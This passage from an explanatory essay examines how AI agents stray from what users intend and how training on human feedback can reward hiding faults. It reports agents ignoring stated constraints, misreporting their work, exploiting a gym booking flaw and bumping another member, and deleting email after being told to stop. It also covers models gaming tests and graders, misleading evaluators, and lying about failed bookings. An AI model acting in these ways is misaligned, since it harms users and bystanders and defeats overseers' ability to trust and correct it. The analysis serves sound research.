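| The agent did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| A command or tool call was malformed | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The most common problem is that agents violate developers' constraints. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Others told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after approval, and the agents ignored these instructions even after repeated complaints.

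Misread intent usually means that the agent chose a plausible but wrong reading of the instruction. For example, a developer who asked for pagination wanted buttons for moving between pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The instruction was underspecified in 44% of the episodes with misread intent, or about 12% of all episodes.

Tang and colleagues also labelled the cause of each episode:

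| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was underspecified, ambiguous or inconsistent | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent expanded the scope of the task | 9.5% |
| The agent lost earlier context | 4.3% |
| The agent's default habits overrode a stated constraint | 2.4% |

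An underspecified instruction is a cause in only 15% of episodes, but some of the others also involve specification gaps. A developer who asks for a small repair rarely adds that the agent shouldn't redesign the surrounding code, so an agent that expands the task may be violating a requirement the developer didn't state. An agent that acts too early may miss information it could have found in the project's files, as in the checkout example. Including episodes where the agent expanded the task or acted too early brings the share to at most 36%, and less if some episodes have more than one of these labels. Episodes without a known cause could raise it further.

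By the same method, up to 43% of episodes are failures to follow something the developer had already said. Many corrections are therefore needed because the agent ignored or lost track of an instruction, and others because its code was faulty. A company that counted every correction as a missing requirement would spend much of its effort helping people write longer instructions when the agents weren't following the existing ones.

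These percentages are approximate. Two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of a test sample, and the labelling model matched their final labels 72% of the time. People who read the same log often disagree about whether the instruction was unclear or the agent disregarded it.

Agents run from the command line broke stated constraints more often than agents in code editors, and underspecified instructions were a cause in a smaller share of their episodes (11% against 18%). People tend to delegate larger tasks on the command line, which gives an agent more time to stop following a rule. But the agents and the kinds of work also differ between the two settings, so the setting itself may not be responsible.

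Episodes per turn declined from February 2025 to April 2026. The share involving faulty code or wrong diagnoses fell, while the share involving constraint violations or inaccurate reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than following a developer's rules or reporting honestly, because working code is easier to measure. Their data don't cover several models released after April 2026.

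### Requirements that appear later

Counting pushback also leaves out the many requirements that users add without complaining. A developer who writes "now make it work on phones too" may be adding something the first instruction left out, and the agent may have done nothing wrong.

Before building their benchmark of incomplete instructions, Liu and colleagues had human annotators read 100 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each. The annotators labelled the first instruction incomplete if an important requirement appeared only later, whether about the scope of the task or about how to do, check or deliver the work. By this standard, 56% of first instructions were incomplete.

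The annotators then examined the later messages that added or changed a requirement. They judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these requirements before the user stated them.

The paper's abstract describes these requirements as ones the agent could have inferred from the project. The detailed method is broader, because it counts all the evidence available up to that point in the session, including results and error messages that the agent's own work had produced. Suppose a developer asks for a button that exports a table. Three further requirements then come up:

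- Dates should use the same format as the rest of the program. The agent could have learned this by reading the code before it started.
- Large tables should export in several parts. The agent could have inferred this after its first version ran out of memory.
- The button should say "Download", because a colleague prefers that word. Nothing in the project or the session would have told the agent this.

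The annotators would count both the dates and the large tables as inferable, but only the dates show that an agent could have worked out what the user wanted before producing anything. The 52% therefore doesn't measure how many requirements appear only in intermediate outputs. It does suggest that users often have to state something the agent already had evidence for.

With only 100 sessions, the true share of incomplete first instructions in SWE-chat could plausibly be between about 46% and 65%. Liu and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. The annotators also judged with hindsight, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was. In a session with 17 messages, some later requirements may belong to a new task that the developer thought of after finishing the first.

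Liu and colleagues' 56% is compatible with Tang and colleagues' 15% because Liu and colleagues counted sessions in which anything important was missing at the start, while Tang and colleagues counted the causes of visible breakdowns. An incomplete instruction leads to a breakdown only if the agent fills the gap badly and the developer objects. Agents often guess correctly, and developers often add the missing detail in their next message without showing frustration.

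### Whether the corrections worked

Logs contain much better evidence of complaints than of successful repairs. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 1,504 of their episodes (9.3%). The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.5% of these cases and corrected itself in 3%, while the developer took over in 5.5%.

The 91.5% figure greatly exaggerates how much agents depend on users to find errors. The researchers found episodes by looking for developer pushback, so the data exclude any mistake an agent noticed and fixed before the developer said anything. The figure is also not the share of corrections that succeed.

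A visible repair followed pushback in 8.5% of all 16,118 episodes. The outcome of nearly all the rest is unknown, because developers rarely confirm that something now works and usually just move on to the next task. In some of these episodes the repair succeeded, and in others the developer fixed the code by hand or gave up.

In the April release of SWE-chat, users pushed back or interrupted in 44% of turns, but a language model still rated 90% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100. Many corrected sessions therefore probably end with something useful. However, a score between 50 and 69 can mean a significant part of the task is unfinished, and the worst sessions may be missing from the dataset because developers never committed the work.

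Problems also tended to return after a session ended. If one session in a project contained an episode, the next session contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Malformed commands were especially likely to recur. A correction made in conversation may be lost when the conversation ends, unless someone records it in the project's instructions. But some projects are harder than others, and some developers complain more, which would produce the same pattern even if every correction carried over to later sessions.

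### Gaps nobody noticed

These counts exclude problems that users failed to see. Baumann and colleagues found a possible example in the code that developers accepted. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after a commit. When agents wrote nearly all of the code, commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it.

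Hardly anyone who requests a new feature specifies that attackers must not be able to run commands on the server, but most developers would want this. The developers had committed the code, so they had probably either missed the weaknesses or decided that they didn't matter. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in the others, so the amount of correction gives little indication of how safe the result is. However, not all of Semgrep's findings are serious. A third of them come from a single rule about how a project refers to outside tools in its automated builds.

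An agent's false report can also prevent a correction. In 23% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the agent misreported its work, for example by falsely claiming that tests had passed or an upload had succeeded. The data include these episodes because a developer checked and complained, but omit cases where the developer believed the report.

Passing real tests can also hide a gap between what people asked for and what they wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one when it was requested.

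The store would be useless to real users, who save values that no program could predict. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to state that a store must keep what people give it. They call this omission the requirement gap, and they distinguish it from the model gap, which is that the tests used values unlike those in real use.

Fixing either problem alone would have left the other. If the researchers had added "store every value" to the requirements but kept the same tests, the agent's version would still have passed. If they had instead tested with random values, that version would have failed, but the requirements would still not have mentioned storage.

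Someone who looked only at the test results and the speed would have had no reason to reject the program. The gap was present in an intermediate output, but a person had to read the code or save unpredictable data to find it. The case also fits the Goodhart pattern described earlier, because the agent improved the measured speed by giving up the program's purpose. Krentsel and colleagues describe a misleading test and do not report any loss of customers' data.

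### Corrections that came too late

TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, which credits the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes a man called Andrew who used Claude through OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a person's behalf. The agent found a weakness in an Australian gym's booking software and used it to book a class further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew later asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it did so by removing another member who was ahead of him.

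Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, and it replied that it couldn't. He had noticed the problem and sent the right correction, but the agent had no way to carry it out.

This looks like a specification gap. According to TechRadar, Andrew had never told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone, presumably because it hadn't occurred to him that it might touch them. He would surely have said no if the agent had asked. The agent also seems to have taken a question about what was possible as permission to act, which Tang and colleagues repeatedly found coding agents doing. And moving someone up a waiting list is an easy goal to pursue badly, because a person can move up either when a place opens or when somebody ahead of them drops off the list.

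The agent had already used a weakness in the software to get around the gym's limit on advance bookings, which might have warned Andrew that it would exploit such weaknesses when doing so helped. But he had wanted that result, and people have less reason to examine a method that has just worked in their favor.

Unlike the other cases, an inbox deletion in February 2026 broke a rule the user had stated. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It continued after she messaged it to stop, until she ran to her computer and ended the process. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction.

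This was a constraint violation. A fuller instruction at the start would not have prevented it, because the agent had lost the sentence that set the constraint. She also tried to correct the agent while it was still working, so the problem was not simply that she noticed too late.

Neither case shows how often agents do this. Newspapers and social media report surprising failures but not the many gym classes that agents book without trouble, and no one knows how many such requests are made in total. The two cases are useful for showing how a correction can fail.

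### Why irreversible actions defeat correction

A correction can repair a mistake only if it reaches an agent that will obey it while what was lost can still be restored. This is usually easy with a draft report, because the user can say what is wrong and the agent can write another version. The correction then fixes the mistake and also prevents the next one. After an irreversible action, a correction can only prevent the next mistake.

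Suppose an agent deletes one message per second from a mailbox, and one in 50 of those deletions is a mistake. When the user checks after five minutes, the agent has deleted 300 messages, 6 of them by mistake. If the messages are in a trash folder, the user can explain the missing rule and recover all 6. If the agent deleted them permanently, explaining the rule protects only the messages it hasn't reached yet. An agent ten times as fast would have permanently deleted 60 messages by mistake in the same time. This illustrates the earlier mathematical result that a faster agent needs more frequent supervision.

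People who discover their requirements by seeing results have the most trouble with irreversible actions. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who realizes that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out the first one. If the agent had first shown a list of proposed refunds, the manager could have learned this before any money was paid out.

Damage to other people is harder still to correct. The gym member who lost a place wasn't part of the conversation and may not have known that an agent was involved. Andrew happened to notice and tried to help, but a user pleased with the new position might never have asked how the agent got it.

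Programmers' logs contain few cases of damage that is hard to reverse. It appeared in 11 of Tang and colleagues' 16,118 episodes, while in 90.5% the only harm was to the developer's effort or trust. With version control, developers can undo most mistakes in code by returning to an earlier commit. An agent that sends letters, pays bills or changes bookings has no equivalent protection, so we can't judge from the few lasting losses in these logs how safe it is to delegate such tasks.

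In most of the 11 cases, an agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorized. One agent published a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to it. In this group, too, the rules had often been clear.

TechRadar's writer responded to the gym incident by adding a rule to every request. The rule requires the agent to use only the options available to an ordinary user, leave other people's bookings alone, and ask before any irreversible action. Obeying such a rule would have prevented Andrew's problem. But Yue had also told her agent to ask first, and in Tang and colleagues' data, coding agents break stated constraints more often than anything else.

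*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) therefore recommends limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent without permission to delete email can't delete it, even if it forgets an instruction not to. Software can also require approval for payments above a certain amount, or keep deleted items for a month. These measures help with both specification gaps and constraint violations because they apply whether or not the user thought of the rule.

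The limits still depend on someone guessing where harm could occur. The gym presumably meant to stop members from removing each other, and the agent found a way around that. Approval requests also work badly if there are too many. A person who has approved 200 deletions one by one will probably not read the next request carefully, so an agent that shows the complete list once may get better supervision than one that asks about each item.

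### A coefficient for genies

The Schneier on Security essay calls its proposed measure of straying agents the "Genie coefficient", after the genies in folk tales who grant a wish exactly as worded. Such a measure could let researchers compare agents on the same requests and count how often each one goes wrong, which the incident reports do not allow.

However, a single number would combine problems that need different solutions. Breaking Yue's rule and removing the gym member would both count as straying from what the user meant, but preventing the first requires an agent that remembers its instructions, and preventing the second requires one that recognizes unstated limits. In Tang and colleagues' results, the overall rate of trouble fell over time while constraint violations made up a growing share of what remained. A coefficient based on the overall rate would show the improvement but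 not the growing share of violations.

Someone also has to decide what the user meant. In a test with invented tasks, such as TiGanEval, researchers can decide this in advance. In real sessions, annotators often disagree about the cause of a complaint, and if the user hasn't formed a preference yet, there is no intended meaning for the agent to miss.

Counting every mistake equally obscures the 11 cases of lasting damage among more than 16,000 episodes, most of which only wasted a developer's time. Giving serious mistakes more weight makes the result depend heavily on a few rare events and on the weights chosen for them. A separate figure for irreversible actions would be easier to interpret, especially for someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their email or bank account.

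An agent could also get a good coefficient by asking for confirmation before every step, or by refusing any request that might go wrong. Users would find this tiresome, and developers who trained their models to improve the coefficient might produce that behavior. Anyone who publishes a coefficient would also need to report how many tasks the agent finished and how many questions it asked.

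## Experiments in which systems are optimised against feedback

An AI system can end up optimising for fewer corrections, much as it could optimise for a Genie coefficient. People correct only the faults they notice, so a system that learns to avoid corrections gains as much from hiding a fault as from fixing it.

Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 errors, of which the reader can see 60. The reader keeps sending corrections until they see no more errors. If the agent has fixed all 60 visible errors, 40 remain. If it has fixed 30 and disguised the other 30, 70 remain. The reader can't tell these outcomes apart, because every remaining error is invisible in both. In the first case the agent disguised nothing, so finding only hidden errors at the end doesn't prove that it learned to hide them.

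### Two proxies in one training method

A correction in an ordinary conversation changes the draft but not the model. The risk is greater when developers train a model on many people's judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

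The reward model's score is a proxy for people's approval, which is itself a proxy for what they want. Either proxy can fail on its own. The reward model may give a high score to something people would immediately reject, or people may approve something they would reject if they knew more about it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was learning to grasp objects but put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators couldn't tell the difference because, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains, they saw the scene from a single angle. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would still have rewarded the trick. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

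### Feedback before and during training

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study of learning from people's comparisons, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons.

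People normally made these comparisons throughout training. When the researchers instead collected them all at the start, the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips showed little of how the agent would later be able to play, so the reward model had learned only part of the real objective.

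Feedback during training can therefore reveal a gap that feedback on early behavior misses. But in this test, a program that knew the real score made the comparisons, so the experiment shows the value of up-to-date feedback from a judge that can't be fooled. People can be fooled, as they were by the robot hand when their view was blocked.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when training continues against a fixed reward model. Because having people compare thousands of outputs would have been expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against the smaller ones.

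They measured the distance d between a language model's outputs and those it gave before optimization (technically, the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The gold score, relative to the start, followed one of two formulas:

- R(d) = d(α − βd) when the reward model picks the best of many answers
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) when reinforcement learning adjusts the language model

The number α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit fades. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and falls. The formulas imply that the gains from picking the best answer disappear at twice the distance at which they peak, and the gains from reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance at which they peak. The reward model's own score keeps improving after the gold score has started to fall, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

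Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of more comparisons, so developers can't learn from their work how much feedback is enough. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

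### Repeated rounds of feedback

If an outdated reward model is the problem, developers can collect new comparisons and train another one. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. In each round, the latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and optimised the language model against it. They varied what each round kept from earlier ones.

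| What a round can keep | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest, a sample from every round, or all of them | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The newest, or a combination of every round's | Little difference with the smallest reward models |
| Language model | The latest version, a partial step toward it, or the original | Restarting from the original was the most reliable |

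In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when optimisation went far enough. By the fourth round, models that were restarted from the original kept a positive score even at large distances from it. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

Part of the improvement came from having more data, since reward models trained on every comparison had 4,000 by the last round. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 also did much better than in the first round, so fresh feedback helped too. The starting point was low, since in Gao and colleagues' setup a reward model would have learned almost nothing from 1,000 comparisons. The language model, with 410 million parameters, was tiny by current standards, and larger systems may stop improving at a different point.

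Over-optimization was hard to undo. When each round continued from the latest language model, the model over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The feedback had improved by then, but the model had already lost much of the variety in its answers. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem because it discards the damaged model but keeps the comparisons already collected.

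The gold model defines what counts as good in these experiments, so its scores can't leave out anything that matters. The experiments show that repeated feedback can repair an inaccurate reward model, but not whether it helps when the judge is mistaken. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for repeated updates has a similar limit, since it assumes that the person can see every relevant attribute.

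### People who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human evaluators who could make mistakes. They recruited 35 people to check answers to questions about long texts and 10 students to check computer programs. Each reader had three minutes to choose between two possible answers after seeing a model's choice and its argument. Each student had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

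For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model based on votes from a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually write only a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
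|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Approval rose although the outputs were hardly more correct. The trained models invented statistics, chose misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. Students spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained and wrote slightly more tests, so the higher approval wasn't due to laziness.

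The evaluators were easy to mislead from the start. Readers were wrong 41% or 43% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. More time, or a chance to question the model, might have helped them. The language models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The result is still important because nobody designed the training to deceive, and because the training never used the evaluators' own tests. Training against two easy tests was enough to produce programs that also got past other simple tests.

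### Revising an essay for a judge

A model can drift toward a judge's preferences within one conversation, without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to improve 23 personal essays by college applicants. The same model, acting as judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, then, acting as author, rewrote it, for a total of five rewrites. Human readers separately scored the versions using the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

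With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. For depth, detail and style, the human scores leveled off after one revision or got worse toward the end. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but people thought the later versions were improving.

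GPT-3.5's scores were close to the human ones when it was given each essay without the earlier exchange, so the problem wasn't simply that it judged essays badly. Its scores diverged clearly from the human ones when author and judge were given the same number of previous versions. When one was given more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Someone who lets an agent revise its work until an AI reviewer approves it might therefore do better to give the last version to a reviewer that hasn't been shown the discussion.

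The study doesn't show whether a person who corrects the same essay five times also becomes a worse judge of it, because none of its human readers read successive revisions of an essay.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected ratings of the newest version and trained it again.

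In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user needs a real ticket, but rates the conversation before finding out whether they have one. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

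In another setting, users described harmful desires to a model acting as a therapist, and the model learned to encourage those desires. In a second version, only some users were likely to reward this, and the model saw background details that hinted at which ones. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and to behave normally with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would then have about a 36% chance of seeing none with these users.

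Adding ordinary safety examples to training reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users in these experiments are told to be exploitable, so the results don't show how often real users reward such behavior. There is at least one real case, though it is milder. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said the likely causes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, a trial with users had looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

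### Systems that can state the objective

A system may pursue a score because it has misunderstood the task, or it may do so even though it can say what the user wanted. Explaining the task again helps in the first case, but in the second the system has little to learn from a correction that repeats information it already has.

METR described cases of the second kind in June 2025. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program faster. The scoring code had already computed the correct answer, so o3 found that answer, returned it and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether conduct like this fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, where the model could usually see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% on a broader set of tasks.

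A model that correctly answers a question about the user's intentions after a task may not have considered them while working, because the question itself may prompt the reflection. Stating the rule before the task is a better test. Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) cites a published result in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview cheated about 20% of the time on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, despite clear instructions not to cheat. Because the instructions ruled out cheating, these cases are constraint violations rather than specification gaps.

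Greenblatt's main evidence is his own work with two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially when the work is hard to check. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, Opus 4.5 described the leftover code as a deliberate choice for compatibility.

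When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it hadn't. He then explicitly told it to remove the old versions. It did only part of this and again didn't mention the rest, so he had to keep asking. Each correction led to some progress, but only because he knew what to ask about.

The model sometimes gamed his safeguards too. He gave it a checklist and software that let it finish only after it had declared the checklist complete, but it sometimes declared this when it wasn't true. It also excused unfinished work by citing time limits that didn't exist. AI reviewers caught many problems, but persuasive write-ups fooled some of them, and they were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it.

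Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded the appearance of success, and he accepts that some of the failures may come from a lack of skill. He doesn't think the models were plotting against him. His account describes one person's use, on unusually difficult tasks with long periods of unsupervised work, and he expects the models to do much better on ordinary programming under close supervision. He thought there was about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but that similar ones were very likely to persist where even experts disagree about quality.

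### Whether trial and correction can still work

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails" (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the danger from advanced AI lies in situations where this process breaks down, either because the first serious failure can't be undone or because nobody sees the problem. He reasoned that if the process is enough to make advanced AI safe, companies will probably succeed, because they already work this way. He also argued that training on human approval makes unseen problems more likely, because it favors whatever looks good to people, including behavior with problems they can't detect.

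The argument shows where extra safety work matters most, but not how common those situations are. Many problems that are invisible in a draft become obvious in use. A shopkeeper who approves the retry module will eventually hear from customers who have paid twice, and can then correct it. The double charge goes uncorrected only if nobody connects the complaints to the module. The security weaknesses in committed code are more worrying, because they may cause no complaints until an attacker finds them.

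Collecting fresh feedback as the system's behavior changes can fix an outdated reward model, as the Pong experiment and the four rounds tested by Wolf and colleagues show. However, Williams and colleagues also collected new ratings in every round, and their model became more manipulative. When raters can't see the failed booking, their new ratings reward the lie again. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of this research, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that models and their evaluators can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

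Giving reviewers better information addresses that problem more directly, as the white lines did for the robot hand, but somebody first had to notice that the robot wasn't holding anything. Greenblatt's reviewers also did best when he told them which kind of cheating to look for. Extra information is most useful when it doesn't come from the system under review. For example, a traveler could check the airline's own record of the booking instead of reading a more detailed message from the agent.

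Developers can also train models on the outcome itself rather than on people's impressions of it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed training signal caused much of the trouble. But rewarding models for passing two easy tests also checked outcomes, and it produced programs that fooled people. An outcome check has to cover enough of what matters that cheating is harder than doing the work. The full set of tests averaged 34 per problem, and few everyday tasks have that many.

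For a toast or a paint color, there is no outcome apart from the person's own judgment. The best check may be to ask again after the party or once the paint has dried, when the agent's description of its work has less influence. Even then, training a model on those later judgments would reward it for influencing them too.
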